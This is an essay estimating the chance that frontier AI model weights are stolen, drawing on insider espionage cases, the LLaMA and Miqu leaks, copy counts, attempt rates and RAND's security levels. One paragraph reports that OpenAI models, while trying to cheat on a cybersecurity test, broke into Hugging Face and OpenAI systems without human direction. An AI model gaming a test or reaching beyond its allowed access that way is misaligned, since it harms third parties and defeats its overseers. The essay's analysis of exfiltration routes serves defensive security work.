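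Prosecutors initially raised the possibility of a foreign connection. They said in a court filing that a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly encouraged Alfozan to join a Saudi AI initiative, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. They also said he had been due to take a one-way flight to Riyadh three days after his arrest. In a later filing, they alleged that he had uploaded some recordings of OpenAI meetings to Dropbox, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*.

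By late November the case looked weaker as an example of espionage. Prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence of spying, trade-secret theft or work for a foreign government. On 24 November the judge, Alex Tse, ordered his release on a $1 million bond and said there was "no spy story" for the moment, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. A prosecutor told the same hearing that investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. The trade-secret material doesn't by itself show theft, since OpenAI engineers may need it for their work.

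Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer, David Rizk, said after the hearing that most or all of the government's concerns would "prove illusory". The court has set a trial date of 20 January, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

Soon after the arrest, Randy Watt, whose consulting firm assesses threats for companies, told reporters that catching one person means there are "half a dozen out there". Seven compromised insiders (the one caught and six others) in a lab of 5,000 would be a rate of 0.14%, between the 0.5% and 0.05% columns of the table. But Watt gave no evidence for the ratio, and prosecutors have since conceded that they know of no evidence that Alfozan was a spy.

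A clearer example of a state using an insider at a technology company comes from Twitter. In 2022, a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former employee, of spying for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he had passed on private information about users linked to critics of the kingdom for hundreds of thousands of dollars. The case shows that a government can buy an employee's help, but the personal data he sold is far smaller than a set of weights.

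If a leading lab gave 1,000 people access to its weights and Dean's 0.5% applied to them, about five would be compromised insiders at any given time. No public case has yet established even one at OpenAI or Anthropic. This is only weak evidence against the 0.5%, because Montes went uncaught for well over a decade in organisations whose job includes catching spies, and the labs have had much less practice at it.

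## Counting the copies

A thief needs only one copy of the weights, and a large lab may have thousands. But the number of copies shouldn't go into the formula the way the number of employees does, because most copies are running in the same few buildings, and adding more there barely improves a thief's chances. One extra copy in a poorly protected place can improve those chances a great deal.

### Why a lab has so many copies

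Most copies exist to serve users. A group of chips can handle a limited number of requests at once, so as demand grows the lab loads the same weights onto more groups. It also wants copies at several sites, so that the service keeps running if one site fails.

Training and research create more copies. During training, a lab regularly saves the weights as a checkpoint so that it can resume after a fault. Late checkpoints may be nearly as capable as the finished model. Researchers load the finished weights to study or adjust them, and the lab keeps backups. RAND warns that some copies, such as leftover checkpoints or a researcher's temporary copy, survive by accident.

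A lab may also keep the same weights in more than one format. According to LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4-Pro model, which has 1.6 trillion weights, in 8-bit and 4-bit versions. The files would take up roughly 1.6 and 0.8 terabytes. A thief might settle for the 4-bit version, because models still work fairly well at that precision. RAND advises labs to assume that an attacker will copy only 4 bits per weight.

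Many of these copies are in buildings the developer doesn't own. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, reports in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* that cloud partners own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Some developers also let customers run a model on their own premises.

Extra copies help protect a lab from losing a model in a fire or disk failure, because only one has to survive. Each copy can also give a thief another chance to steal the model. A lab therefore can't protect its weights just by deleting every spare, since an accident could then destroy the only copy left.

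### Estimating the number of running copies

The leading closed labs don't seem to publish how many copies of their models they run. The best public figures come from DeepSeek. DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), a repost of the company's account of its serving system, covers one day in February 2025. That day, DeepSeek served its V3 and R1 models from an average of about 227 machines, with a peak of 278, and each machine had eight chips.

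DeepSeek used separate groups of machines to read users' text and to write the answers. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) gives the group sizes as 4 machines for reading and 18 machines (144 chips) for writing. Each group held a full set of weights spread across its chips. The machines in use at the peak would have run about 69 copies if all of them had been reading, and about 15 if all had been writing.

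DeepSeek didn't publish a count of running copies, but its traffic figures allow a closer estimate. Its models read 608 billion tokens (fragments of words) that day and wrote 168 billion. At the average speeds in the overview, that would take about 95 machines for reading and 131 for writing. The repost appears to give those speeds per chip, but they match the size of the fleet only if they are per machine. In that case, DeepSeek had about 24 reading groups and 7 writing groups, or roughly 31 running copies across the two models.

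The models wrote each answer at 20 to 22 tokens a second, so they must have been writing about 90,000 answers at once, using only about seven loaded sets of weights. Forecasts sometimes use "copies" to mean AI workers rather than loaded sets of weights. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, for example, estimates how many copies of its models a leading lab could run to automate research in 2027. Thousands of these workers can share one loaded set of weights, so an estimate of theft should not use the number of workers.

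The number of copies is harder to estimate for bigger labs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates the computing power used by five leading developers, but doesn't separate serving from research and training. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* acknowledges that outsiders know little about the design of closed models, and that design affects how many chips each copy needs.

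A very rough estimate is still possible. LMSYS tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on groups of 16 and 32 chips. Nvidia's recent GB200 and GB300 racks have 72 chips each, enough for two to four such groups, and Epoch AI estimates that about 48,000 racks have been sold. If one lab used 5% of them to serve a model of similar size, it could run roughly 5,000 to 10,000 copies. The 5% is a guess, and a closed model may need many more or many fewer chips. The imagined lab's 10,000 copies are plausible, but no reliable source confirms a similar number for any real lab.

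### Why copies at one site share one risk

The imagined lab has 10,000 copies, each with a 0.01% chance of leaking in a given year. The 63% chance that at least one leaks that year assumes that failing to steal one copy doesn't lower a thief's chance of stealing the next.

Extra copies at a single site usually don't give a thief another independent chance. The copies run the same software, so a flaw that exposes one exposes all of them. The same keys decrypt them, the same administrators can reach them, and stolen data has to leave through the same network exits. All the copies are safe unless those protections fail, and a thief who gets past them needs only one copy.

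A single running copy can also be spread over many machines. DeepSeek split each copy of the weights it used for writing answers across 18, so a thief who took one machine would have only part of the model.

RAND's proposals for SL4 also protect copies as a group. RAND would keep weights in isolated setups, each of which can be a whole data centre. Hardware would limit the total data leaving a setup to, for example, 5% of the size of the weights per year, so sending out a full set would take 20 years. If the lab stored each weight in 16 bits and the thief wanted only 4, sending them out would still take five years. The limit works equally well whether the data centre runs one copy or 1,000. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't meet these requirements, so current sites may be much easier to steal from.

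It makes more sense to assign the risk to the site. If each of the lab's 10 sites independently has a 0.5% chance of a completed theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.995^10, or 4.9%. That figure doesn't depend on how many copies each site runs. If the lab doubled its running copies to meet demand, the per-copy estimate would rise from 63% to 86%, even though the locks, keys and exits had not changed.

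The 63% figure is possible. With 1,000 copies at each site, a 0.01% chance per copy amounts to a 9.5% chance per site, and ten sites at 9.5% each give 63%. Someone could reasonably believe this about a badly defended lab, but they would need evidence that each site has nearly a one in ten chance of losing the weights every year. Stating the risk as 0.01% per copy makes it look small, but the estimate still needs the same evidence.

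A bigger site is somewhat riskier because it needs more technicians and throws away more hardware. RAND points to several companies that failed to destroy the data on hard drives before disposing of them. This justifies raising the estimate for a large site, perhaps from 0.5% to 0.7%, but not multiplying it by the number of copies. Sites may also share software and administrators, in which case even ten separate trials is too many.

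A new copy of the weights adds much risk mainly when it gives a thief a way in that the existing copies don't. Another running copy in the same data hall almost never does, but a copy at a new site does, because the site has its own doors, network connections and local staff. A new operator adds its own administrators and security practices, and its employees become potential insiders. Copying the weights to a less protected place, such as a research server, also gives the thief a new way in, even if the lab already owns the building.

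### The weakest copy

Suppose nine of the lab's sites still have a 0.5% chance of theft, but the tenth has a 10% chance because the lab set it up in a hurry. The chance of at least one theft in the year is then 1 − 0.995^9 × 0.9, or 14%. The weak site accounts for more than two-thirds of the expected thefts. If the lab made the other nine sites perfectly secure, the chance would fall only to 10%. Securing the weak site as well as the others would cut it to 4.9%.

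A forgotten copy can be worse than a weak site because nobody is watching it. RAND warns that a lab's security team may not know that a backup or a researcher's copy exists, or may know but not have invested in protecting it. RAND stresses that attackers can steal weights through such a copy even when the lab's security is otherwise comprehensive.

RAND's real examples involve data other than model weights. Thieves stole a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee's laptop that held personal records of 17.5 million people. Attackers got Uber's user data from backups on a less secure system that the company didn't use for its live service. In 2017, a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB device in the street with confidential security plans on it.

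Most of those files were probably much smaller than a frontier model's weights, so the cases could exaggerate how easily weights leak. But in 2023, Microsoft accidentally made 38 terabytes of confidential data public, easily enough to hold a set of weights, because a token allowed access to more data than intended. The data included backups of employees' workstations. RAND lists the incident under configuration errors.

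RAND's advice to centralise copies becomes stricter at each security level:

| Security level | Where copies of the weights may be |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Mainly, but not only, in cloud data centres |
| SL2 | Only on servers; researchers may make untracked copies, but the lab must block or regularly search for any that break its security rules |
| SL3 | In a few centrally managed locations; at most 20 people can make copies, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each one |
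| SL4 | In isolated setups, with hardware limits on the rate at which data can leave |
| SL5 | On a network with no outside connection, except for copies in production use |

Even an SL2 lab may therefore not know how many copies it has. A press release from RAND (2024) listed centralising copies among urgent measures that it said labs could all achieve within a year. None of the measures was widely implemented at the time, but some labs may have done so since.

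A fake copy of the weights can occasionally make a lab safer, and it doesn't add a copy that a thief could use. At SL3, RAND suggests leaving one on a poorly secured server that no employee can access, so that anyone who opens it triggers an alarm. RAND acknowledges that many experts think such decoys are ineffective.

### How LLaMA and a Mistral model leaked

Both known leaks of leading models began with copies that the developer had given to outsiders. In February 2023, Meta released LLaMA, a language model with up to 65 billion weights, to researchers it approved case by case. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that government officials and members of civil society could also get access. Meta let approved applicants download the full weights, whereas Google, Microsoft and OpenAI let the public use their newest models only through an interface.

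Someone leaked the model within days. CyberScoop reports that a download link appeared on the message board 4chan and spread quickly. The link was a torrent, which lets people download a file from one another, so there was no central server for the owner to shut down.

An independent AI researcher known online as shawwn (2023), who helped spread the model, posted an interview transcript in which he describes what happened next. He says Meta sent each approved applicant a download link, and the leaker had accidentally left a working one among the torrent's files. shawwn used it to download LLaMA straight from Meta at 220 megabytes a second, then told everyone else about it. Meta shut the link off within two hours. About 90 minutes after he started on a replacement, he had put a full copy on another company's servers, and he assumed that thousands of people were able to download it.

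He thought that Meta could identify the leaker by matching the exposed link to its list of recipients. That might help Meta punish someone, but it couldn't undo the leak. A model's size also offers little protection when nothing restricts outbound transfers. At 220 megabytes a second, the speed of this download, even a 1.6-terabyte model would take about two hours to copy.

It is unclear how many people had LLaMA before the leak. In a June 2023 letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), asked how many researchers Meta had approved and how it had vetted them. They argued that Meta should have expected the model to spread, given the "seemingly minimal protections" on its release. After the leak, Meta said it would continue its open research practices, according to Fortune's *Meta's large language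 model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023).

The Mistral leak came from an employee of a customer with early access. On about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the model was Mistral's. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes him calling it an old model that Mistral had "distributed quite openly". Mistral had built the model on Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers.

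Mensch said that the main training finished in September 2023, on the day Mistral released its 7B model, so the finished weights had existed for only about four months when they leaked. The leaked version was compressed and had a watermark, a hidden mark that can help to trace a copy. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that it still beat every language model except GPT-4 on one benchmark.

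These leaks are weak evidence about theft from a closed lab. Neither leaker had to break into Meta or Mistral, or get a huge file past their monitoring, because the developers had already sent the weights to outsiders. The leakers also wanted everyone to have the model, while a government that stole one would probably keep it secret.

They are much better evidence about the danger of giving copies to more organisations. The cumulative argument works fairly well here, because each recipient has its own staff, computers and reasons to leak. If Meta had sent LLaMA to 500 people and each independently had a 0.5% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would have been 92%. I invented the 500 and the 0.5%, but the example shows how a leak could become likely even though Meta had good reason to trust each recipient.

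The same reasoning applies to a closed lab that lets customers run its model on their own premises. Suppose the imagined lab keeps its 10 sites at 0.5% each and adds 50 customer installations, each with a 1% annual chance of losing the weights. The chance of at least one theft in a year rises from 4.9% to 42%, even if the 50 installations add only 50 running copies to the existing 10,000.

A lab could reduce this risk with confidential computing, which makes the weights readable only inside protected hardware that runs approved code. A customer could then use the model without being able to open its files. But RAND warned in 2024 that the versions available for AI chips didn't protect against physical attacks, which are easiest for whoever owns the building.

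## Counting the years and the attempts

If each of the imagined lab's 10 sites has a 0.5% chance of a completed theft in a year, the lab as a whole has a 4.9% chance. If nothing changed, the chance of at least one theft would reach 39% after 10 years and 92% after 50. But the yearly chance is unlikely to stay the same for even five years, because attackers are getting better tools and labs can tighten their security. Outsiders also don't know how often anyone tries to steal weights.

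### When the annual rate changes

If the annual rate stays at r, the chance of at least one theft over T years is 1 − e^(−rT). If it changes, we have to add up the rates for each year:

1. The chance of getting through the first year without a theft is e^(−r₁), where r₁ is that year's average rate.
2. The chance of getting through the second year as well is e^(−r₁) × e^(−r₂), which equals e^(−(r₁ + r₂)).
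3. After any number of years, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − e^(−R), where R is the sum of the yearly rates.

A theft is certain in the long run only if R grows without limit. Each row of this table starts from a rate of 0.1 in the first year:

| What happens to the rate | Chance within 5 years | Within 20 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by half each year | 73% | almost 100% | certain |
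| Stays at 0.1 | 39% | 86% | certain |
| Falls by a fifth each year | 29% | 39% | 39% |
| Halves each year | 18% | 18% | 18% |

If the rate starts at 0.1 and halves each year, R, the sum of the yearly rates, never exceeds 0.2, so the chance of a theft never exceeds 18%, however long the lab exists. If the rate falls more slowly, a theft may still be certain eventually. For example, if the rate is 0.1 in the first year, half of that in the second, a third in the third and so on, R grows without limit, but the chance of a theft doesn't pass 50% for more than 570 years. Someone who says that a theft is certain "given enough time" is therefore assuming that the rate won't fall quickly, and the time needed may be very long.

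AI gives strong reason to expect the rate to rise, at least for a while. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face without human direction while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The attack used at least three previously unknown flaws in the two companies' systems, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also got into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026).

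Human attackers can use similar tools. The Hacktron AI researchers used Anthropic's Claude to help them reach OpenAI's main code repository, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026).

RAND defines its classes of attacker by people, time and money. If AI could do most of the work of a 100-person team, a criminal gang might manage an attack that used to need a state agency. In *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, a post about why people might steal weights, Banerjee considers theft by less capable attackers very unlikely, though he allows that it could happen if AI helps attackers much more than defenders.

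Defenders can lower the theft rate. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running trained models, with hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. The drawbacks are limited connectivity and software that operators can't freely change. The proposal suggests that a lab willing to accept these restrictions could lower its rate steeply, though the design has no effect until a lab builds it.

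Dean expects a top-priority government effort to take about 12 months to bring a US lab from SL3 to SL5. In his scenario, this effort is partly a response to China's theft of the leading model. Improvements made after a theft can prevent only later thefts.

Suppose the imagined lab's theft rate is 0.1 this year, rises to 0.3 next year as attackers get better tools, then drops to 0.05 and halves every year after that. The rates add up to 0.5, with three-fifths of that coming from the second year, which gives a 39% chance of at least one theft. If the lab made its improvements a year earlier and avoided the 0.3 year, the chance would be 18%.

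### How many attempts would a state make?

Another way to estimate the rate is to multiply the number of attempts per year by the average chance that an attempt succeeds, but both numbers are hard to find.

RAND scored 38 methods of attack from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility) for each class of attacker. Bribery, for example, scores 4 for crime syndicates and 5 for top-priority state operations. RAND assumed that the victim was an average technology company with SL1 security. It also counted an attack as successful if it directly helped the attacker get closer to the weights, even if getting them out would take several other attacks. For both reasons, a score of 5 does not mean that theft is nearly certain.

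Dean's standard is a 95% chance of stopping an attempt made in under two months. This is closer to what we need because it concerns the theft itself. Suppose a state makes one independent attempt every two months against a lab that only just meets this standard. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.95^6, or 26%, in a year and 1 − 0.95^30, or 79%, in five years.

The result depends heavily on the number of attempts and on the lab's success rate:

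| Attempts per year | Lab stops 95%: theft within 1 year | Within 5 years | Lab stops 99%: theft within 1 year | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 23% | 1% | 5% |
| 6 | 26% | 79% | 6% | 26% |
| 20 | 64% | 99% | 18% | 63% |

A lab that faces six theft attempts a year would have to stop about 99.8% of them to keep its five-year risk down to 5%. A security standard based on single attempts can therefore sound much safer than it is.

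A leading state seems able to staff and fund six attempts a year. RAND defines a standard operation by a leading state agency as one that involves about 100 people for a year and costs up to $10 million. Starting one every two months would mean running about six at once, with about 600 people and up to $60 million a year. By comparison, a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and a former FBI director implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers. Later attempts may also be cheaper than the first, because states reuse their tools and infrastructure.

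States have many other targets, though. RAND says the top nations can carry out more than 100 such operations a year, but doesn't make clear whether that is each nation or all of them together. US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, against all their targets combined. Six operations a year against one AI lab would make that lab a major priority.

A state that cared this much might prefer a single top-priority operation. Even the most capable states run only a handful of these, so none could mount six a year against one lab, but one might be enough. Dean judged that OpenAI and Anthropic were only at SL2 in December 2024, and he expected the leading US labs to stay there until 2026. If a lab at that level had only an even chance of stopping a serious state operation, two operations would give a 75% chance of theft.

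Some states may try to steal weights less often because they have a cheaper alternative. In distillation, a company trains its own model on another model's answers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a US think tank, warns that distillation gets around the defences US companies have built to protect their weights. It adds that Anthropic and OpenAI have documented large-scale distillation by several named Chinese entities. A distilled model is an imitation, so a state may still want the original, but it would gain less from stealing it.

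Attackers may also hold back because a lab that discovers a theft will tighten its security. Banerjee suggests that they might therefore have only "one chance", although he wouldn't be surprised if they had many, because security is hard. An attacker who expects one chance has good reason to prepare longer, so fewer attempts could mean that each is more likely to succeed.

Failed attempts can change the odds too. Suppose the first attempt has a 5% chance of success. If the lab learns enough from each failure to halve the next attempt's chance, the total chance of a theft never exceeds 9.7%, even if the state keeps trying forever. If the state instead learns enough from each failure to raise the next attempt's chance by half, six attempts give a 70% chance. The 26% in the table assumes that neither side learns anything and that the attempts don't share a cause, such as a flaw they all rely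 on.

What counts as an attempt also matters. The 5% chance of a completed theft applies only to a serious, well-resourced effort to take the weights. It would be absurdly high for each of the thousands of phishing emails a lab may receive in a year.

### What can a clean record tell us?

Instead of guessing the number of attempts, we could count the thefts that have happened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, reports no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. It presumably treats the LLaMA and Mistral cases as leaks rather than thefts. No confirmed theft seems to have become public since, despite the break-ins at OpenAI in 2026.

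Suppose for illustration that this record amounts to 20 lab-years without a theft, such as five labs for four years each. We can work out how high the annual rate could be before such a record became surprising:

1. At a rate of r per lab, the chance of 20 lab-years without a theft is e^(−20r).
2. This chance falls to 5% when 20r is about 3, because e^(−3) is about 0.05.
3. So r is about 3/20, or 0.15 thefts per lab per year.

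The 95% upper bound on the yearly rate is 0.15, because if the true rate were higher, there would be less than a 5% chance of observing no events. The bound is 3 divided by the number of years observed, a shortcut statisticians call the "rule of three".

The true rate could be far below this bound. Twenty lab-years without a theft would be unsurprising at a rate of 0.01 thefts per lab-year, and even less surprising at 0.0001. At 0.15, a single lab has a 14% chance of a theft in one year and a 53% chance in five. Across five labs, the chance of at least one theft in five years would be 98% if each had a rate of 0.15, but 2.5% if each had a rate of 0.001. The same record is therefore consistent with theft being either nearly certain or unlikely over that period.

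A single estimate requires an assumption about which rates were plausible before we saw the record. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every yearly chance from 0% to 100% as equally likely at the start. With no thefts in n lab-years, his rule gives an estimated chance of 1/(n + 2) for a theft in the next lab-year. For 20 lab-years, this is 1/22, or about 4.5%.

Laplace's starting assumption is rather pessimistic here, since it implies a 50% chance of theft in the first year. Another common starting assumption, named after Harold Jeffreys, gives more weight to chances near 0% and 100% and produces an estimate of 2.4% from the same record. Neither method uses any information about AI labs beyond this record, so Laplace's would also give 4.5% for any other event that hadn't happened in twenty lab-years, such as a meteorite strike.

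For five labs over the next five years, or 25 lab-years, Laplace's method gives a 54% chance (1 − 21/46) of at least one theft. Putting the 4.5% into the cumulative formula as though it were a known rate would wrongly give 69%, because the formula ignores that each further clean year would be evidence that the true chance is less than 4.5%.

The choice of 20 lab-years is also doubtful. A model from several years ago was worth less to a thief, and fewer governments were interested in it, so an old lab-year may be weak evidence about a new one. If only the last five lab-years were relevant, the upper bound would be 0.6 a year and Laplace's estimate would be 14%. But labs were probably easier to steal from in the past, which would make the older years without a theft more reassuring.

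### Thefts that nobody has reported

The upper bound of 0.15 assumes that the public would know about every theft. If only 30% of thefts become known, the expected number of known thefts in 20 lab-years is 20 × 0.3 × r, and setting this equal to 3 gives a bound of 0.5 thefts per lab per year. At that rate we would expect ten thefts, three of them known, with a 5% chance that none had become known. Laplace's estimate also rises, from 4.5% to about 15%.

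If only 10% of thefts become known, the bound is 1.5 thefts per lab per year, or about 30 in 20 lab-years. A clean public record couldn't rule out 30 hidden thefts, though the calculation is not evidence that they happened.

For attacks by capable states, a figure of 10% or less is plausible. RAND says that most intrusions by the most sophisticated hacking groups last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed also said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concludes that an analysis based only on detected operations would systematically underestimate how often advanced attacks happen and how feasible they are. A delay of years is a particular problem for AI because most of the lab-years in any sample are recent, so thefts in those years may not have been discovered yet.

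A theft would be much easier to notice if the thief published the model or sold access to it. Banerjee points out that the developer could then probably recognise it. For example, the developer could train its model to respond unusually to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on the suspect model. But he also thinks a state such as Russia would usually gain little from selling access, because it lacks the chips to compete with OpenAI on price. A government that used the model only in secret would avoid this test.

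The clean record is therefore fairly good evidence that thefts followed by open use are rare, but weak evidence about secret thefts. Dean assumes, however, that the US government would find out about China's theft within a month. If he is right, officials and labs may have a much more informative record than outsiders, though they might not publish it.

### Numerical forecasts

Dean's workshop poll found a "strong consensus" that a state actor would steal a frontier US model before 2030. This is hard to turn into a rate, because a group has a strong consensus if every member thinks a theft is more likely than not, whether they individually put the probability at 55% or 99%.

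Public forecasting sites offer percentages, mostly from very few people. Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* includes a question on whether the weights of any frontier lab's AI system will be "stolen or leaked" before 2030. In December 2024, the median among six forecasters was 65%.

A 65% chance over about five years implies a rate of 0.21 a year for the whole industry. Divided among five labs, that is 0.042 each, close to the 4.5% from Laplace's rule. The agreement is partly luck, because it depends on choosing five labs and 20 lab-years. The question is also easier to satisfy than most versions of the argument, because leaks count as well as thefts and the model can be outdated.

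A stricter question on Manifold, where people bet play money, had a surprisingly high implied probability of 41% in May 2026, with 36 traders. The market, *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of...*, resolves to yes if Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses before 2027 that it suffered a cyberattack and believes the attacker stole the weights of a proprietary model. The attack must have happened after the market opened.

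With about seven months left, a price of 41% implied roughly 0.9 disclosed thefts a year across the four labs, or 0.23 per lab. This is higher than the bound of 0.15 from 20 clean lab-years, even though the market doesn't count thefts that labs never notice or disclose. The traders could have been right if they expected attackers to improve very quickly, but otherwise the price looks too high.

Two traders, apparently automated accounts, argued in the comments that it was. One estimated 18%, noting that Anthropic had disclosed unauthorised access to a preview of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 but said that nobody stole the weights. The other estimated about 25% and stressed that a thief must succeed in taking weights, rather than code or data, and that the company must then announce the theft. Companies have an incentive to play down a breach, so someone could bet against disclosure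 while believing that a theft is likely.

Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July...* asks whether anyone will confirm that the AI agents in the Hugging Face attack copied out any OpenAI weights. In September 2026, 14 forecasters put the chance of confirmation at 7%. Their figure covers one incident, so it can't serve as an annual rate.

In May 2022, Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022) asked whether OPT-175B, a Meta language model, would be leaked or hacked before 2023. The median of 57 forecasters was 1%, and no leak happened. Meta's LLaMA leaked about two months after the deadline. The forecasters may have been right about OPT-175B, but anyone who used the absence of a leak to estimate the risk for Meta's next model would have been badly misled.

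## The steps between a compromised person and a completed theft

A foreign intelligence service that recruits someone at a lab still has to get the weights out. The recruit must complete several steps, and failing at any one of them prevents the theft. The chances of completing each step multiply, so a theft can be unlikely even if no single step is very hard.

### What the thief must get right

The thief has to do four things:

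1. Reach the weights, which many insiders can't open directly.
2. Obtain a full set in readable form. The lab may encrypt the files, and one running copy may occupy many machines.
3. Move the set out, past any monitoring and any limits on outgoing data.
4. Finish before anyone notices and steps in.

In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo divides a hacker's attack in much the same way, into getting into the network, moving around inside it, overcoming protections such as encryption, and staying undetected. An insider is already in the network. Staying undetected may be easier than it sounds. Nevo describes how hackers, apparently backed by Russia's foreign intelligence service, hid a backdoor in updates to SolarWinds software. They were inside their victims' networks for about 14 months before anyone caught them.

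Suppose a compromised insider has a 30% chance of reaching the weights, then a 30% chance of obtaining a full readable set, and then a 40% chance of moving it out before anyone steps in. The chance of a completed theft is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 3.6%. Multiplying the figures is valid even if the steps aren't independent, as long as each figure is the chance of success for a thief who has completed the earlier steps.

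Errors in these figures also multiply. If all three should have been 1.5 times as high (45%, 45% and 60%), the chance of a theft would be about 12%, more than three times the first estimate.

### Five insiders

Dean's starting rate implies about five compromised insiders among 1,000 people with access. If all five try to steal the weights and each faces separate barriers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.964^5, or 17%. Barriers are separate when, for example, one insider's manager refuses a request for access but another insider's manager might approve one.

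Other barriers are the same for everyone. If a hardware limit on outgoing data works, it stops all five insiders. If it has a flaw that lets one through, it probably lets the others through as well. The more barriers the insiders share, the less the state gains from having five of them:

| Barriers that stop all five insiders or none | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| Moving the set out | 15% |
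| Obtaining a readable set and moving it out | 10% |
| All three | 3.6% |

These figures assume that the insiders work alone. If the insiders' handlers could coordinate them, one insider might reach the weights, another might decrypt them and a third might create a way to get them out. With separate barriers, and if any insider's success at a step counted for the whole group, the chance of a theft would be 64%. A lab can make this harder by keeping its staff from finding out who controls the other steps.

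### When two people must approve

RAND recommends that labs at SL3 and above require more than one person to authorise sensitive actions involving the weights. If each person independently has a 0.5% chance of being a compromised insider, the chance that two particular people are both compromised is 0.5% squared, or 1 in 40,000.

The squared figure applies if the lab picks the second person and the thief can't influence the choice. If the thief can choose whom to ask, what matters is whether any two compromised insiders exist among the people who can approve. A group of 50 contains 1,225 possible pairs, so the chance is much higher than 1 in 40,000:

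| People who can approve | At least one compromised | At least two compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.5% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 22% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 96% |

A two-person rule therefore helps a great deal when few people can approve, but hardly at all when 1,000 can. The last column is somewhat pessimistic, because two compromised insiders may work for different states, or for the same state without knowing about each other.

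The rule can also fail when only one person is compromised. A busy colleague may approve a request without reading it. If that happens 30% of the time, the second approval cuts the risk by a factor of about three rather than 200. A thief who has stolen a colleague's login can supply both approvals. The rule also doesn't prevent theft through a route that needs no approval, such as a forgotten backup.

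### Two, four and eight layers

RAND calls for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, in case some controls fail. It reasons that a lab at SL3 must assume attackers have access or abilities it doesn't expect, and that leading states may know of large numbers of software flaws that nobody else knows about.

If a thief had a 20% chance of getting through each layer, independently of the others, the chance of getting through all of them would be 4% for two layers, 0.16% for four and about 1 in 390,000 for eight. The eight-layer figure implies far more protection than RAND claims for an SL5 system, which it says only could plausibly stop most top-priority state operations.

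Each layer of security is weaker against a stronger attacker. Suppose a criminal gang has a 24% chance of getting through each of two layers, a state agency has a 49% chance at each of four, and a top-priority state operation has a 70% chance at each of eight. Each attacker then has a 5.8% chance of getting through every layer. On these invented figures, a lab needs eight layers against the strongest attacker to be as safe as it is with two against a gang.

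The chances of getting through each layer multiply only along a single route. RAND warns that different kinds of attack can often act as independent paths to the weights, and that extra spending against one kind doesn't make up for gaps elsewhere. If one route has four layers and another has one, and a thief has a 20% chance of getting through each layer, the total chance of theft is 20.1%, nearly all of it from the second route.

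The experts RAND interviewed agreed more about which measures to include than about which are most effective. Limiting the rate of outgoing data caused heated debate. Some experts thought it incredibly useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive. An estimate of how likely a security layer is to stop a theft doesn't deserve much trust if experts can't agree on whether the layer works.

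The labs have said a little publicly about their barriers. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced stricter protection for the model's weights, including two-person authorisation for access and limits on outgoing data. OpenAI has said that its main code repository contains no weights. These statements are some evidence that a compromised insider faces several barriers, but we can't tell from them how often the barriers fail.

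### When extra guards make a site less safe

Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear accidents, argued in 2004 that adding guards to a nuclear site can reduce its security. One reason is that the new guards can share a weakness with the existing ones or be compromised themselves. If each guard has a 0.5% chance of being compromised and any one guard can open the vault, going from 10 guards to 20 raises the chance of having at least one compromised guard from 4.9% to 9.5%. The same applies to security staff at a lab who need administrator access to the systems they monitor.

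Sagan also argued that guards relax when they expect someone else to catch whatever they miss. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 90% of improper requests for access to weights. Two equally careful reviewers would together miss 1%. But if each relaxes and catches 60%, together they miss 16%, more than the 10% that one careful reviewer misses. Two reviewers are better than one only if each still catches more than about 68%.

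His third reason is that people who feel safer take more risks. A lab that trusts its eight layers might give more staff access to the weights, or store copies in more places.

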